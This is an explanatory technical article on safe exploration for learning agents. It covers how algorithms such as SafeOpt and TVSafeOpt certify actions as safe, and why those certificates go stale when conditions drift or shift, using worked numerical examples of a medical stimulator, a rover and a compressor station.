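# Stale safety certificates for pessimistic agents in changing environments

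## What is a safety certificate, and how does a cautious agent earn one?

In machine learning and control engineering, a safety certificate is a data-based statement that an action is safe with a stated probability under stated assumptions. Engineers want certificates for systems that learn by trial and error on real equipment or on people, such as a drone that tunes its own flight controller, a rover that crosses unmapped ground, or a stimulator that searches for the electrical pattern that best helps a patient with a spinal injury. Without certificates, trial and error might well find good settings in all of these cases, but it could wreck the drone or hurt the patient in the process.

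An agent is a learning program that repeatedly chooses an action, observes a noisy result and uses that result to choose again. A pessimistic agent judges each action by the worst outcome its evidence still allows, and takes only actions for which that outcome is acceptable. Its certified set contains the actions that currently have a certificate. Because the evidence comes from the past, it may no longer describe current conditions after motors wear, patients' bodies adapt or opponents learn. A certificate is stale when the agent earned it under conditions that no longer hold but still uses it.

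### Actions, states and limits

In the simplest setting, each action x has a safety value f(x) that the agent doesn't know, and the action counts as unsafe if f(x) is below a threshold h. In each round the agent picks an action and sees f(x) plus random noise. It must never pick an unsafe action. Researchers call this a bandit problem, in which the choice in one round doesn't affect which actions are available in the next.

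A rover is different, because where it drives now determines where it can drive next. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. The agent looks for a policy, a way of choosing an action in every state, that collects as much reward as possible over time. A constrained MDP also has one or more safety quantities, and the policy must keep each within a limit.

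How strict the limit is depends on how it is defined. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) caps the expected total cost of an episode. If each collision costs 1, this limits the average number of collisions, so an unlucky episode can include several without violating the limit. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) requires the safety value to stay above the threshold in every state the agent visits, so a single bad step violates the limit.

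Unlike in a bandit problem, an agent that moves between states may reach one that is safe to occupy but from which it cannot safely return. Murali and colleagues therefore admit a state to the certified set only if the agent can reach it from states already in the set and can return from it. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, had earlier pointed out that most exploration algorithms assume any mistake can eventually be undone, but a helicopter crash, for example, cannot. They count a policy as safe if, whenever the operator recalls the agent, it can get home with at least a probability that the user sets. Whether a policy is safe also depends on what the agent knows. In one of their examples, there are two equally likely maps, each with a way home through a different place, so an agent that cannot tell which map is correct should not set out.

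### Optimism for learning, pessimism for safety

Learning algorithms are usually optimistic, meaning that when the agent is uncertain about several actions, it tries the one that might turn out best. It then either gains reward or learns to avoid that action. This works well when a bad trial loses only a little reward. It is dangerous when a bad trial can break a robot, because optimism favours the actions the agent knows least about.

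A pessimistic agent judges an action by how bad it could be, given the agent's uncertainty. An agent that relies on pessimism alone may keep repeating actions it already trusts and never find out that something better was also safe.

Many methods therefore use both attitudes, but for different questions. For example, an agent using ActSafe, an algorithm by As and colleagues, learns from its data a set of plausible models of how the world responds to its actions. In the practical version, it admits a policy only if the expected cost stays within the limit under the least favourable of those models. It then picks the admitted policy that, under a favourable model, would lead through the most uncertain territory. In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, ActSafe incurred no safety costs over ten episodes. A version that planned with the average model instead of the pessimistic one did incur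 them, as did an exploration method with no safety rule, but ActSafe's final reward was lower.

The result is clearest in these small problems. For tasks with camera input, ActSafe switches to neural networks, and a network with random initial weights gives no basis for judging what is safe. Every method therefore got a warm-up of 200,000 steps during which violations carried no penalty. After that, ActSafe broke the limits far less than its rivals did, but the agent had already explored without regard for safety.

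*Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) applies the same division to an agent that nobody can reset, such as a racing car on a continuous run. Each plan must keep the car safe under every plausible model and lead to an informative state under at least one. If the car doesn't reach that state, the agent still learns from the gap between plan and outcome. How much pessimism to use is partly a matter of tuning. In the cart-pole tests in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), more pessimism made the agent stay within its limits more reliably without a large loss of performance. The paper still treats the trade-off between pessimism and exploration as inherent.

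### SafeOpt, step by step

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the bandit algorithm that shows most plainly how an agent earns a certificate. In its original form, a single function f gives both the reward and the safety value. For example, a therapy should work as well as possible and must never score below the safety threshold h.

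The agent begins with a seed set, a few actions that someone already knows to be safe. Without a seed set, it would have no permissible first action.

To infer f from a few noisy measurements, SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values of f at two actions are correlated, based on how similar the actions are. After each measurement, the model gives each action a mean μ(x), which is the current best estimate of f(x), and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near measured actions and grows with distance from them.

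The agent uses these to compute a confidence interval, μ(x) ± √β · σ(x), whose ends are the lower confidence bound ℓ(x) and the upper confidence bound u(x). A larger β widens the interval and makes the agent more cautious. Sui and colleagues also intersect each new interval with all the earlier ones for that action, so the lower bound never falls and the upper bound never rises.

Next comes the step that lets the agent certify actions it has never tried. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its values at two actions never differ by more than L times the distance between them:

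|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Suppose x already holds a certificate. In the worst case f(x) is only ℓ(x), and f falls as steeply as L permits on the way to x′. If the result is still high enough, that is, if

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

then x′ is safe as well and joins the certified set.

SafeOpt uses optimistic estimates to choose which action to try next, but only among actions it has already certified using pessimistic ones. It considers two groups of certified actions. Potential maximisers might still turn out to be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the set. Potential expanders would bring at least one new action into the set if their value turned out to be as high as their upper bound. The agent takes the action with the widest interval across both groups.

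Sui and colleagues compared this rule with a simpler one that always takes the certified action with the highest upper bound. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it neglected unpromising actions near the edge of the certified set that would have let it certify better actions beyond. Later versions separate the two roles of f. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to a reward function and several separate safety functions, all of which must stay within their limits.

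### A small example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a physician has a stimulator with four settings, numbered 1 to 4. A response score below h = 5 means harm, and the scores of neighbouring settings differ by at most L = 2 points. The physician knows only that setting 1 is safe. The intervals used here replace those a Gaussian process would supply.

At the start, the lower bound for setting 1 is 5, exactly the threshold. Setting 2 could be as low as 5 − 2 = 3, so it gets no certificate. The agent then measures setting 1, which narrows the interval there to between 7.4 and 8.9. Setting 2 can now be no lower than 7.4 − 2 = 5.4, so it is certified before the agent has tried it. Setting 3 could still be as low as 7.4 − 4 = 3.4, so it remains uncertified.

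Setting 2 now has the wider interval, say from 5.5 to 9.9. It might be the best setting, and measuring it might also show that setting 3 is safe, so the agent tries it next. The measurement narrows the interval to between 7.2 and 8.4, which guarantees setting 3 at least 7.2 − 2 = 5.2. The agent then measures setting 3 and gets an interval from 5.6 to 6.6. The growth stops there because even the upper end would guarantee setting 4 only 6.6 − 2 = 4.6, which is too low.

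| Setting | True score (hidden from the agent) | Interval once measured | Joins the certified set | Margin above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 7.4 to 8.9 | at the start | 2.4 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 7.2 to 8.4 | after the test of setting 1 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 5.6 to 6.6 | after the test of setting 2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 5.5 | never measured | never | none |

The last column gives each action's margin, the distance by which its lower confidence bound clears the threshold. Setting 4 is in fact safe, with a true score of 5.5. The agent will never learn this under the Lipschitz rule, since even exact knowledge of setting 3 would guarantee a score of only 6.1 − 2 = 4.1 for setting 4. The certified set can therefore leave out safe actions even when everything works as intended, so Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt with the best action an agent could reach by safe steps from the seed set, not with the best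 action overall.

### What the certificate promises

The guarantee has two parts, which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. First, every action the agent takes has f(x) ≥ h. Second, after a finite number of rounds the agent can name an action whose value is within a chosen tolerance ε of the best it could have reached safely, given that it can learn f only to within ε.

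The δ covers the whole run. With δ = 0.05, the chance that the agent ever takes an unsafe action during the run is at most 5 percent, which is a much stronger guarantee than a 5 percent risk in each round. But it doesn't limit how bad the outcome can be in runs where an unsafe action does occur.

The safety argument is by induction. The seed actions are safe by assumption. In each round, if all current members of the set are safe and the intervals contain the true values, the Lipschitz condition ensures that each new member is safe too. The guarantee therefore depends on the intervals and L being correct.

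The safety guarantee held up fairly well in tests. Sui and colleagues had SafeOpt recommend films from a database of real ratings. Each film's rating was hidden until the algorithm picked it, and the average rating served as the threshold. For one viewer, who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, SafeOpt's first four suggestions all scored above the threshold. GP-UCB, a standard optimistic algorithm, suggested *So I Married an Axe Murderer* fourth, and it scored below. Over longer runs SafeOpt made unsafe suggestions, but very rarely. A second test, with data from 351 spinal stimulations in rats, gave similar results. Both tests used recorded data, so the viewers' tastes and the rats' responses to stimulation could not change partway through.

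### What the certificate rests on

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that when an agent must learn how its world behaves, no policy can be certified safe without some structural assumption about that world. SafeOpt makes five assumptions: the seed set is safe, the kernel suits f and a bound on f's irregularity is known, f's Lipschitz constant is known, the noise is well behaved, and f does not change over time.

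The bound on irregularity is the most awkward. Formally, it is a bound on the norm of f in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the family of functions the kernel can describe, and it enters the formula for β. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that users can hardly ever derive this bound from what they know about a machine or a patient. The theoretical β also tends to be so large that the certified set cannot grow. Every implementation they knew of had instead set the multiplier of σ(x) by a rule of thumb, often to 2 or 3.

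They tested how often that shortcut fails. On randomly generated functions, with a multiplier of 2, the true function left its interval at one or more points in an average of 2,727 of 10,000 data sets, though this number varied enormously between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a single function with the same multiplier, and 2,862 of the runs took at least one unsafe action. This test used only one function and one threshold, so the rate will not carry over to other problems. But the certificates failed this often even though the function was smooth and did not change over time, and the noise was mild.

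An advantage of the Lipschitz constant is that an engineer can picture it as the steepest slope f could have. But it is typically unknown, according to *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), and a value large enough to be safe in the worst case can stop the certified set from growing at all. Murali and colleagues, who also rely on a known L, consider it easier to estimate from data than the norm bound. Fiedler and colleagues object that estimating it requires trials, which would already have to be safe. This objection seems right for a first deployment with no earlier data, but it has less force where a simulator or records from a similar machine exist.

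The noise assumption rules out measurements that are occasionally wildly wrong. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) name radar sensors, laser sensors and network delays as cases where this assumption fails. Their method instead requires that the user can draw samples from the actual noise.

The remaining assumption is that f does not change. It is easy to overlook because the formulas include no time argument for f, only an action. SafeOpt depends on this assumption in two ways. The Gaussian process treats a measurement from the first round as no less relevant than one from a minute ago, and the intersection of intervals preserves the highest lower bound an action has ever had. The certified set can therefore grow but never shrink. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization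 on Quadcopters*, observe that all SafeOpt methods assume that safe decisions remain safe, so an action that has since become dangerous can keep its certificate.

An environment is non-stationary if its dynamics, rewards or safety limits change over time. Holzapfel and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee safety in advance against arbitrary change, so anyone proposing a method has to specify which kind of change it is built for.

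- Gradual drift moves safety values a little at every step, as wear does, and Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, model it with a known cap on the movement per step.
- Abrupt change leaves the values alone for a while and then shifts them all at once, as when a part breaks.
- Recurring conditions come and go, like the weather outside a heated building, so that data from the last cold spell may be useful again in the next one.
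- Change caused by other parties comes from people or programs that alter their behaviour, sometimes in response to the agent itself, as when an attacker looks for the input that a filter wrongly treats as safe.

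## Why does caution about old data not protect against change?

A pessimistic agent allows for error in its measurements of a quantity, but it assumes that the quantity is fixed. Each new measurement makes it less cautious, even if the quantity has changed. All four kinds of change can therefore leave it with stale certificates.

### Where age drops out of the calculation

In SafeOpt, with the kernel and noise level fixed, the standard deviation σ(x) does not depend on the age or results of the measurements. New readings move the mean μ(x), but they narrow the confidence interval just as much when they contradict all earlier readings as when they agree with them.

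Newer estimators have the same property. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements at nearby actions, which is much cheaper to compute. For a single safety value and κ > 1, their bound on the estimation error is

L·λ + 2s · √( ln(D·√(1+κ)/δ) / κ ),

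where λ is the radius of the neighbourhood, s the noise level, D the number of actions and κ the weighted count of measurements nearby. The first term allows for differences between neighbouring actions and stays constant. The second shrinks roughly with the square root of κ, and a reading from last year adds as much to κ as one from this morning. Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, get a similar square-root rate for a related problem. One of their motivating examples is inventory management in markets with changing demand, yet their model gives the safety constraints fixed coefficients.

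The survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) also describes SafeOpt's rule of intersecting each interval with the earlier ones, which stops certificates from lapsing. The rule makes sense in a fixed world, where a lower bound that was valid last month is still valid today. SafeOpt's theoretical multiplier also grows with the number of rounds, so without the rule an interval could widen even though nothing had gone wrong. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) also prevents lapses, by including in its certified set every action that passes the test now or has passed it before. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which tunes communication networks, likewise keeps all earlier members in the set.

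### A certificate that outlives its facts

Suppose the agent from the stimulator example settles on setting 2, whose true score is 7.8, and applies it once a day. For simplicity, assume the agent considers only this setting. Each reading has noise with standard deviation 1, and the agent's interval is the average of all n readings plus or minus 2/√n. After 100 days, if the noise averages out, the interval runs from 7.6 to 8.0, well above the threshold of 5.

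Overnight an electrode shifts. The true score falls to 4.5 and stays there, so setting 2 now harms the patient.

| Sessions since the change | True score | Interval from all readings | Lower bound after intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 7.60 to 8.00 | 7.60 |
| 14 | 4.5 | 7.21 to 7.58 | 7.60 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 6.01 to 6.29 | 7.60 |
| 500 | 4.5 | 4.97 to 5.13 | 7.60 |

Without intersection, the lower bound first drops below 5 after the 465th harmful session. If the agent had seen only 10 good days instead of 100, the drop would have taken 31 harmful sessions. So a long safe record makes the agent slower to give up an action that has become dangerous.

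With intersection, the lower bound never drops. After 14 harmful sessions the upper bound has fallen below it, so no possible score fits the interval. That contradiction is strong evidence of a change, but SafeOpt, as Sui and colleagues describe it, does not check for it. SafeOpt would stop measuring setting 2, since the interval has no width left to reduce, but it would not withdraw the certificate. When the search ends, the algorithm recommends the certified action with the highest lower bound, which could well be setting 2. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by widening each old interval before they intersect it with the new one.

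A stale bound can also keep neighbouring settings certified. With L = 2, the bound of 7.6 implies that setting 3 scores at least 5.6, so setting 3 stays certified. If the shift lowered every score by 3.3, the true score of setting 3 is now 2.8.

### Every candidate world stands still

A larger safety multiplier would hardly have helped. With 3 in place of 2, the lower bound after 100 good days would have been 7.5 instead of 7.6. The multiplier would have had to be 33 for the bound to reach 4.5, and 66 after 400 good days, because the interval keeps narrowing while the possible drop stays the same size. An agent with such a large multiplier would never have certified setting 2.

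The agent considers every function f that fits its data and assumes the least favourable one. However unfavourable, each of these functions gives setting 2 the same score tomorrow as today, so the agent's worst case does not include a change in f. Likewise, a δ of 0.05 limits only the chance that noise misleads the agent about a fixed f, and does not cover the chance that f changes.

### Robust planning and the two kinds of nature

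Robust Markov decision processes might seem to fill this gap, since they let the world vary while the agent acts. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, set out to protect a planner from errors in its estimated transition probabilities, to which the best policy can be very sensitive. They replace each estimate with a set P(s,a) of possible distributions over the next state. An imaginary opponent, nature, then picks the distribution that hurts the planner most:

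V(s) = maxₐ min over p in P(s,a) of Eₚ[ r(s,a,s′) + γ·V(s′) ].

Here V(s) is the best reward the planner can guarantee from state s, r is the immediate reward, and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards.

In this game, a fixed nature picks one distribution for each state and action and keeps it. A time-varying nature may pick again at every step, even when the agent returns to the same state and takes the same action. Iyengar calls these the static and dynamic adversaries and discusses where each fits. A time-varying nature fits a road network, where a driver may return to a junction so much later that conditions have changed. A fixed nature may be more realistic for a data network, where return visits to a node come very quickly.

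A policy that does well against the time-varying nature will tolerate any sequence of changes that stays inside the set P(s,a). But nature's freedom to change its choice matters less than one might expect. Iyengar proves that if the agent follows the same decision rule at every step of an endless discounted problem, its guaranteed value is the same whether nature chooses once or at every step. The most damaging choice against an unchanging rule is the same each time, so nature gains nothing by choosing again, and the agent's protection comes from the size of the set.

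The uncertainty set also comes from old data. In the shorter paper *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui acknowledge a compromise. Accurate confidence sets are much easier to build for a fixed world, but planning against a fixed nature seems hard. Planning against a time-varying nature is easy, but the sets it needs are hard to estimate. They therefore solve the time-varying problem with sets "derived from a stationarity assumption". Since a time-varying nature can do everything a fixed one can, the solution errs on the safe side for a fixed world. They let nature vary to make the computation tractable, not to model drift.

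Iyengar's sets show how little room this leaves. With n observations of a state and action, the set contains every distribution p with

D(p‖p̂) ≤ F⁻¹(ω) / (2n),

where p̂ is the observed frequency, D measures how far p is from p̂, ω is the chosen confidence level and F is a chi-squared distribution function. Take a rover that got stuck on 5 of 100 crossings of a slope. At 95 percent confidence, the set allows a risk of up to about 9.8 percent. After 500 failures in 10,000 crossings, it allows only about 5.4 percent. If rain then raises the risk to 20 percent, neither set contains the truth, and the rover with more experience is further from it. Nature may choose again at each crossing, but only from a range that no longer matters.

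Iyengar's own tests also concern estimation error. He estimated randomly generated problems from one long run of a fixed process, then compared a robust policy with an ordinary one. At 95 percent confidence, the robust policy earned about 15 percent less than the ordinary one under the estimated model, but its worst-case reward was more than 2.5 times as high. That is a good trade-off, but he took the worst case over the same data-based sets, so the figures don't show how the policy would perform if the world moved outside those sets.

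Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the set grow instead. The set starts as a single model of the present and widens with every step the agent looks ahead, at a rate that depends on how fast the world can change. This covers change, but they assume that the agent has a correct model of the present whenever it plans. An agent that learns from noisy trials has to estimate that model from data, some of which are already old.

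### Doubt that never goes away

In economics, Epstein and Schneider's *Learning Under Ambiguity* (2007) models learning that never removes all doubt. They use "ambiguity" to mean uncertainty for which the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, and they introduce it with examples involving urns.

An urn holds five balls, each black or white. A coin toss decides the colour of one of them. All we know about the other four is that at least one is black and at least one is white. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, shows it and puts it back. A cautious person who considers every permitted mixture puts the chance of black at 0.3 before the first draw, since only one of the four other balls may be black. If 60 percent of a long series of draws are black, this person can conclude that three of the five balls are black and no longer needs to consider other mixtures.

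Now suppose that before each draw a new administrator, who knows nothing of earlier rounds, replaces the four other balls under the same rule but leaves the coin ball in place. After the same long series, a person can become confident that the coin ball is black, but the next administrator may still add one, two or three black balls. The chance of black on the next draw is then between 0.4 and 0.8, and a cautious person keeps using 0.4 no matter how many draws there have been.

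In the formal model, a parameter θ stands for the lasting feature that the agent can learn about, here the coin ball. A set 𝓛 of likelihoods stands for the influences that vary in ways the agent doesn't understand and can't learn. Each likelihood is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation for every θ. The agent's beliefs about the next observation combine every surviving belief about θ with every member of 𝓛. Epstein and Schneider prove that if the observed frequencies settle down and one value of θ explains them best, then under mild conditions the agent's beliefs converge on that value. But 𝓛 never shrinks, so the agent ends up with a constant amount of ambiguity.

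Doubt about θ can also grow temporarily. After each observation, the agent re-examines its explanations of the whole history and discards those that fit much worse than the best one. In one simulated series, a run of black balls narrowed the range of beliefs about the coin ball, then a single white ball widened it again. SafeOpt's σ(x) cannot grow in response to a surprising observation.

A bet counts as safe here only if it wins at least half the time. Someone who believes the urn is fixed certifies a bet on black after seeing 60 percent black, and is wrong as soon as an administrator puts in only one other black ball. Someone who allows for changing urns never certifies the bet, and so avoids that mistake. But if the administrators happen to keep the average at 60 percent, this person will keep turning down a good bet no matter how much data they see.

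In their investment example, Epstein and Schneider write the average monthly return as θ + λₜ, where the investor can learn θ but knows only that λₜ stays within ±λ̄. An agent could treat safety values the same way, subtracting a fixed allowance λ̄ from every lower bound in addition to the estimation error. In the original stimulator example, settings 1, 2 and 3 had margins of 2.4, 2.2 and 0.6. An allowance of 1 would remove setting 3's certificate and leave the other two. An allowance of 3.3, enough for the shifted electrode, would leave no setting certified.

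Someone also has to choose the allowance beforehand, because the model takes the division between learnable and unlearnable features as given. The model also assumes the same memoryless mechanism in every period, so the unexplained influences vary within a constant range around a constant θ. This assumption suits a patient whose responses differ from day to day, but not a wearing motor, because the centre of the motor's range moves. If someone secretly swapped the black coin ball for a white one, the chance of black could fall to 0.2, while the agent would at first still treat 0.4 as the worst case.

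### Two ways to be wrong

An agent that allows for change can make two errors. It can keep a certificate for an action that has become dangerous, or drop one for an action that is still safe. When readings are noisy, guarding against either error makes the other more likely.

Suppose the stimulator drops a setting as soon as one reading falls below 5. After the electrode shift, setting 2 would last less than two sessions on average, instead of 465. But even without a shift, noise would make the stimulator drop setting 2 about once a year, and setting 3, whose true score is 6.1, would last about a week. If the rule required two low readings in a row, setting 3 would last about two months on average, but a setting whose true score had fallen to 4.5 would last three or four sessions.

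The agent can also discover more easily that it has kept a bad certificate than that it has dropped a good one. Keeping a bad certificate does harm, but each harmful session yields a reading that may expose the mistake. Once the agent drops a good certificate, it stops taking that action and gets no more readings there, so it can restore the certificate only through neighbouring actions or with outside help. An agent that drops all its certificates has no permitted action left, and doing nothing is unsafe for a drone in the air.

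## How long does a certificate last if the speed of change is bounded?

For a wearing motor, the allowance for change has to grow as the evidence ages. The drift rate is a cap on how far any safety value can move in one time step. If an engineer can provide this cap, the agent can work out how bad an action could have become since its last reading and withdraw the certificate before that worst case crosses the threshold.

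Li and colleagues build the idea into SafeOpt. In their algorithm, TVSafeOpt (TV stands for time-varying), the reward and the safety values depend on the time t as well as on the action x. The user supplies a drift rate L(t) such that

|f(x, t+1) − f(x, t)| ≤ L(t)

for every action and every safety function. The rate may differ from step to step. The safety threshold is 0, so an action's margin is simply its lower bound.

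Earlier extensions of SafeOpt could take time as an input, but they needed a known safe action for every time step. TVSafeOpt needs known safe actions only at the start, because it carries the certified set forward from one step to the next.

### How readings lose weight with age

TVSafeOpt's Gaussian process uses a kernel with two factors, one for the distance between actions and one for the time between readings. In the experiments, the time factor for two readings n steps apart is

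exp(−n² / 2τ²),

where the user chooses the time scale τ. With τ = 15, a reading's correlation with the current value of the same action is 0.61 after 15 steps, 0.14 after 30 and 0.01 after 45. The standard deviation σ(x), which in SafeOpt can only shrink, therefore grows again when the agent leaves an action alone.

### One step of the algorithm

At each step the agent computes a fresh interval, μ(x) ± √β · σ(x), for the present moment. It also takes the interval from the previous step, widens it by the drift rate at both ends, and keeps only the overlap of the two. Suppose the old interval ran from 0.60 to 1.40 and the drift rate is 0.05. Widening gives 0.55 to 1.45. If the fresh interval runs from 0.40 to 1.20, the overlap is 0.55 to 1.20. The new lower bound is thus the higher of two candidates:

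ℓ_new = max( ℓ_old − L, μ − √β · σ ).

To certify an action x′, the agent then needs some action x from the previous certified set with

ℓ(x) − Lₓ · d(x, x′) − L(t) ≥ 0,

where Lₓ is the Lipschitz constant across actions. The two actions may be the same, in which case the distance is zero. The proof of safety at the present step does not need the final subtraction, since ℓ(x) is already a valid bound for the present. Subtracting L(t) ensures that the action will still be safe one step later.

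Unlike in SafeOpt, the certified set can shrink, because a lower bound can fall by L at every step unless new readings prevent this. An action that drops out can return only if a remaining member of the set certifies it, so if the set empties, no action can return and the algorithm stops. Li and colleagues note that the set can empty because no safe action exists any more, or because the bounds were so conservative that they excluded every safe action. The algorithm doesn't specify what to do next, which is a problem for a machine that has to keep running.

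Even the seed actions can lose their certificates. The algorithm sets their initial lower bound to L(0), so they must start with a margin of at least one step's drift, although the paper's written assumption requires only a positive safety value. After one step the bound falls to 0, which is too low to certify them if the drift rate is positive. A seed action therefore stays certified only if the first measurement, at that action or a nearby one, raises its lower bound enough.

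### The expiry date

Suppose the agent stops measuring an action whose lower bound is m, and the drift rate is a constant L. After n steps the bound is at least m − n·L, and the action stays certified as long as m − n·L − L ≥ 0. The certificate therefore lasts at least

n = ⌊m / L⌋ − 1

further steps, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With a lower bound of 0.6 and a drift rate of 0.05, that is 11 steps. At 0.10 it is 5. In the first case the true value cannot fall below the threshold until after step 12, so the agent gives up the action one step before it has to. The certificate may last longer if the fresh interval or a neighbouring action supports it.

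If the physician in the stimulator example stops testing, the margins of 2.4, 2.2 and 0.6 keep the three settings certified for the following numbers of further sessions:

| Drift rate per session | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 47 | 43 | 11 |
| 0.10 | 23 | 21 | 5 |
| 0.30 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 2 | no certificate |

A certificate's margin measures only confidence in a fixed world, but when the world changes at a bounded speed, a larger margin also makes the certificate last longer. Certificates for the actions nearest the limit expire first, and if the most rewarding action is among them, the agent has to re-test it often to keep it available. How many certificates the agent can keep valid depends on how often it can re-test.

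### What the theorems cover

The safety theorem holds for a world that never stops changing. With probability at least 1 − δ, every action in the certified set is safe at every time step. The theorem assumes a safe seed set, well-behaved noise, correct values for Lₓ and L(t), and a kernel that suits the functions over actions and time together. The multiplier must also be

√β = B + s · √( 2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ),

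where B bounds the irregularity of the functions, s is the noise level and γ is the most that the readings so far could have revealed about the functions.

A correct drift rate does not make up for a wrong kernel. The agent keeps the higher of the two candidate lower bounds, which is sound only if both are valid. If τ is too long, the agent trusts old readings too much and the fresh interval is too narrow. The interval's lower end can then lie above the true value, and the agent will use it even though the other bound is valid.

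The second theorem concerns reward and applies only if the problem becomes stationary. It guarantees about as much reward as the best action reachable from the seed set by safe steps, each of which must leave a reserve of ε + L̄. Here ε is the chosen tolerance and L̄ is at least the sum of all drift rates over the run, so the reserve can be very large. At a drift rate of 0.05 per step, L̄ reaches 1 after 20 steps. If no seed action has a margin above 1, the reachable set never grows beyond the seeds, and the theorem guarantees only about as much reward as the best seed action.

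The theorem may also fail to limit how long the agent needs. It sets the deadline at the first step k for which k / (β·γ) exceeds a constant divided by ε². With a fixed time scale, readings taken far apart are almost independent, so γ keeps growing roughly in proportion to k, and β grows with it. The ratio then eventually falls, so for a small ε there may be no such k. The result therefore seems informative only if τ is long compared with the time the agent needs to learn. Tokmak and colleagues have a similar theorem for their method for general noise, and they say that a finite deadline requires a limit on the growth of β that they do not establish.

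### Two tests, and the version behind them

Li and colleagues first tested TVSafeOpt on an artificial problem. The actions are points in a square, and the safe ones form a disc that slides back and forth every 50 steps. The seed action is safe at the start but becomes unsafe when the disc moves away. SafeOpt kept it certified throughout, while TVSafeOpt dropped it in time.

The second test simulates a gas-compressor station over about 80 days. The agent sets the flow through each of three compressors to save power. The flows must meet a share of the demand and stay within each machine's operating limits. Demand and operating conditions change, and the compressors degrade.

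The table compares TVSafeOpt with SafeOpt. The first results column gives the number of unsafe actions in the certified set, whether or not the agent took them. Regret is the total reward lost relative to the true optimum.

| Test | Unsafe actions in the certified set | Share of the truly safe region covered | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding disc, 5 runs | −99.99% | −21.0% | −66.9% |
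| Compressors, 10 runs | −70.4% | −39.3% | +42.1% |

The certified set became safer and smaller in both tests, but regret fell in the sliding-disc test and rose in the compressor-station test. This may be because the best action in the disc test, according to its formulas, is always the centre of the square, which stays safe throughout, so an agent that finds it has no need to move. In the compressor station, the best flows change with demand, and a cautious agent has trouble following them. Li and colleagues likewise attribute the rise in regret to the small certified set and the large changes in reward between steps. For comparison, an event-triggered method by Holzapfel and colleagues, which restarts its search when it detects a change, removed 84.4 percent of the unsafe actions in the disc test.

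These figures most likely test a version of the algorithm without Lipschitz constants, rather than the one in the safety theorem. The constants are hard to estimate, so an appendix offers this version, which certifies every action whose lower bound is at least 0. The paper doesn't say which version produced the results, but it lists no values of Lₓ or L(t) for either test, and its reproducibility checklist describes the appendix's changes as necessary for practical implementation.

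The theorem as stated does not cover that version. If the kernel and β were right, the confidence intervals alone would give a similar safety guarantee, but the listed settings leave out β. Tokmak and colleagues point out that a similar shortcut in ordinary SafeOpt also gives up the guarantees on exploration. In the compressor test, some unsafe actions remained in the certified set, so at least one condition for the guarantee probably failed.

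Without a drift rate, the kernel's time scale determines when a certificate expires. The appendix leaves open how to widen old intervals without L(t), so suppose the agent uses only the fresh ones. Take a single, almost noise-free reading of 0.6, a multiplier of 2 and a prior standard deviation of 1. After n steps the lower bound is

0.6 · exp(−n² / 2τ²) − 2 · √( 1 − exp(−n² / τ²) ).

The certificate lasts 4 steps with τ = 15, the value for safety in the disc test, and 23 steps with τ = 80, the value for most of the compressor limits. The compressor run lasted about 80 days, so with a time scale of 80 days, the first day's readings still count for a good deal at the end. If demand changed on a shorter time scale, the weight given to old readings may be why unsafe actions remained.

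### An earlier method for agents that move

Even when drift is bounded, a place that was safe when a rover left it may be unsafe by the time the rover returns. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) combines a kernel over space and time with a drift rate for this case. Its agent enters a state only if it can reach that state from the last certified set and then move to a state that will be safe at the next step.

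This definition is circular, because the certified set for the present depends on the one for the next step, which the agent doesn't have yet. Wachi and colleagues replace the future set with the states that would still be safe after two steps of worst-case drift from the latest bounds. The agent also favours states with high estimated safety values, since these are likely to stay safe for longer.

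In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, the cautious agent never entered an unsafe state, while a version that ignored time failed in 36. The cautious agent also certified 43 percent of the truly safe states, compared with 28 percent for the version that ignored time, whose map of the world was wrong.

A second test used real images of a square kilometre near the Moon's south pole, where a solar-powered rover has to stay in the light. The agent took no unsafe actions, while the version that ignored time took 17. However, Wachi and colleagues had only five images and filled in the rest of the 200 time steps by linear interpolation. This spreads each change in light evenly over about 50 steps, whereas the edge of a real shadow can cross a rover quickly. Wachi and colleagues exclude hazards that appear suddenly between one step and the next.

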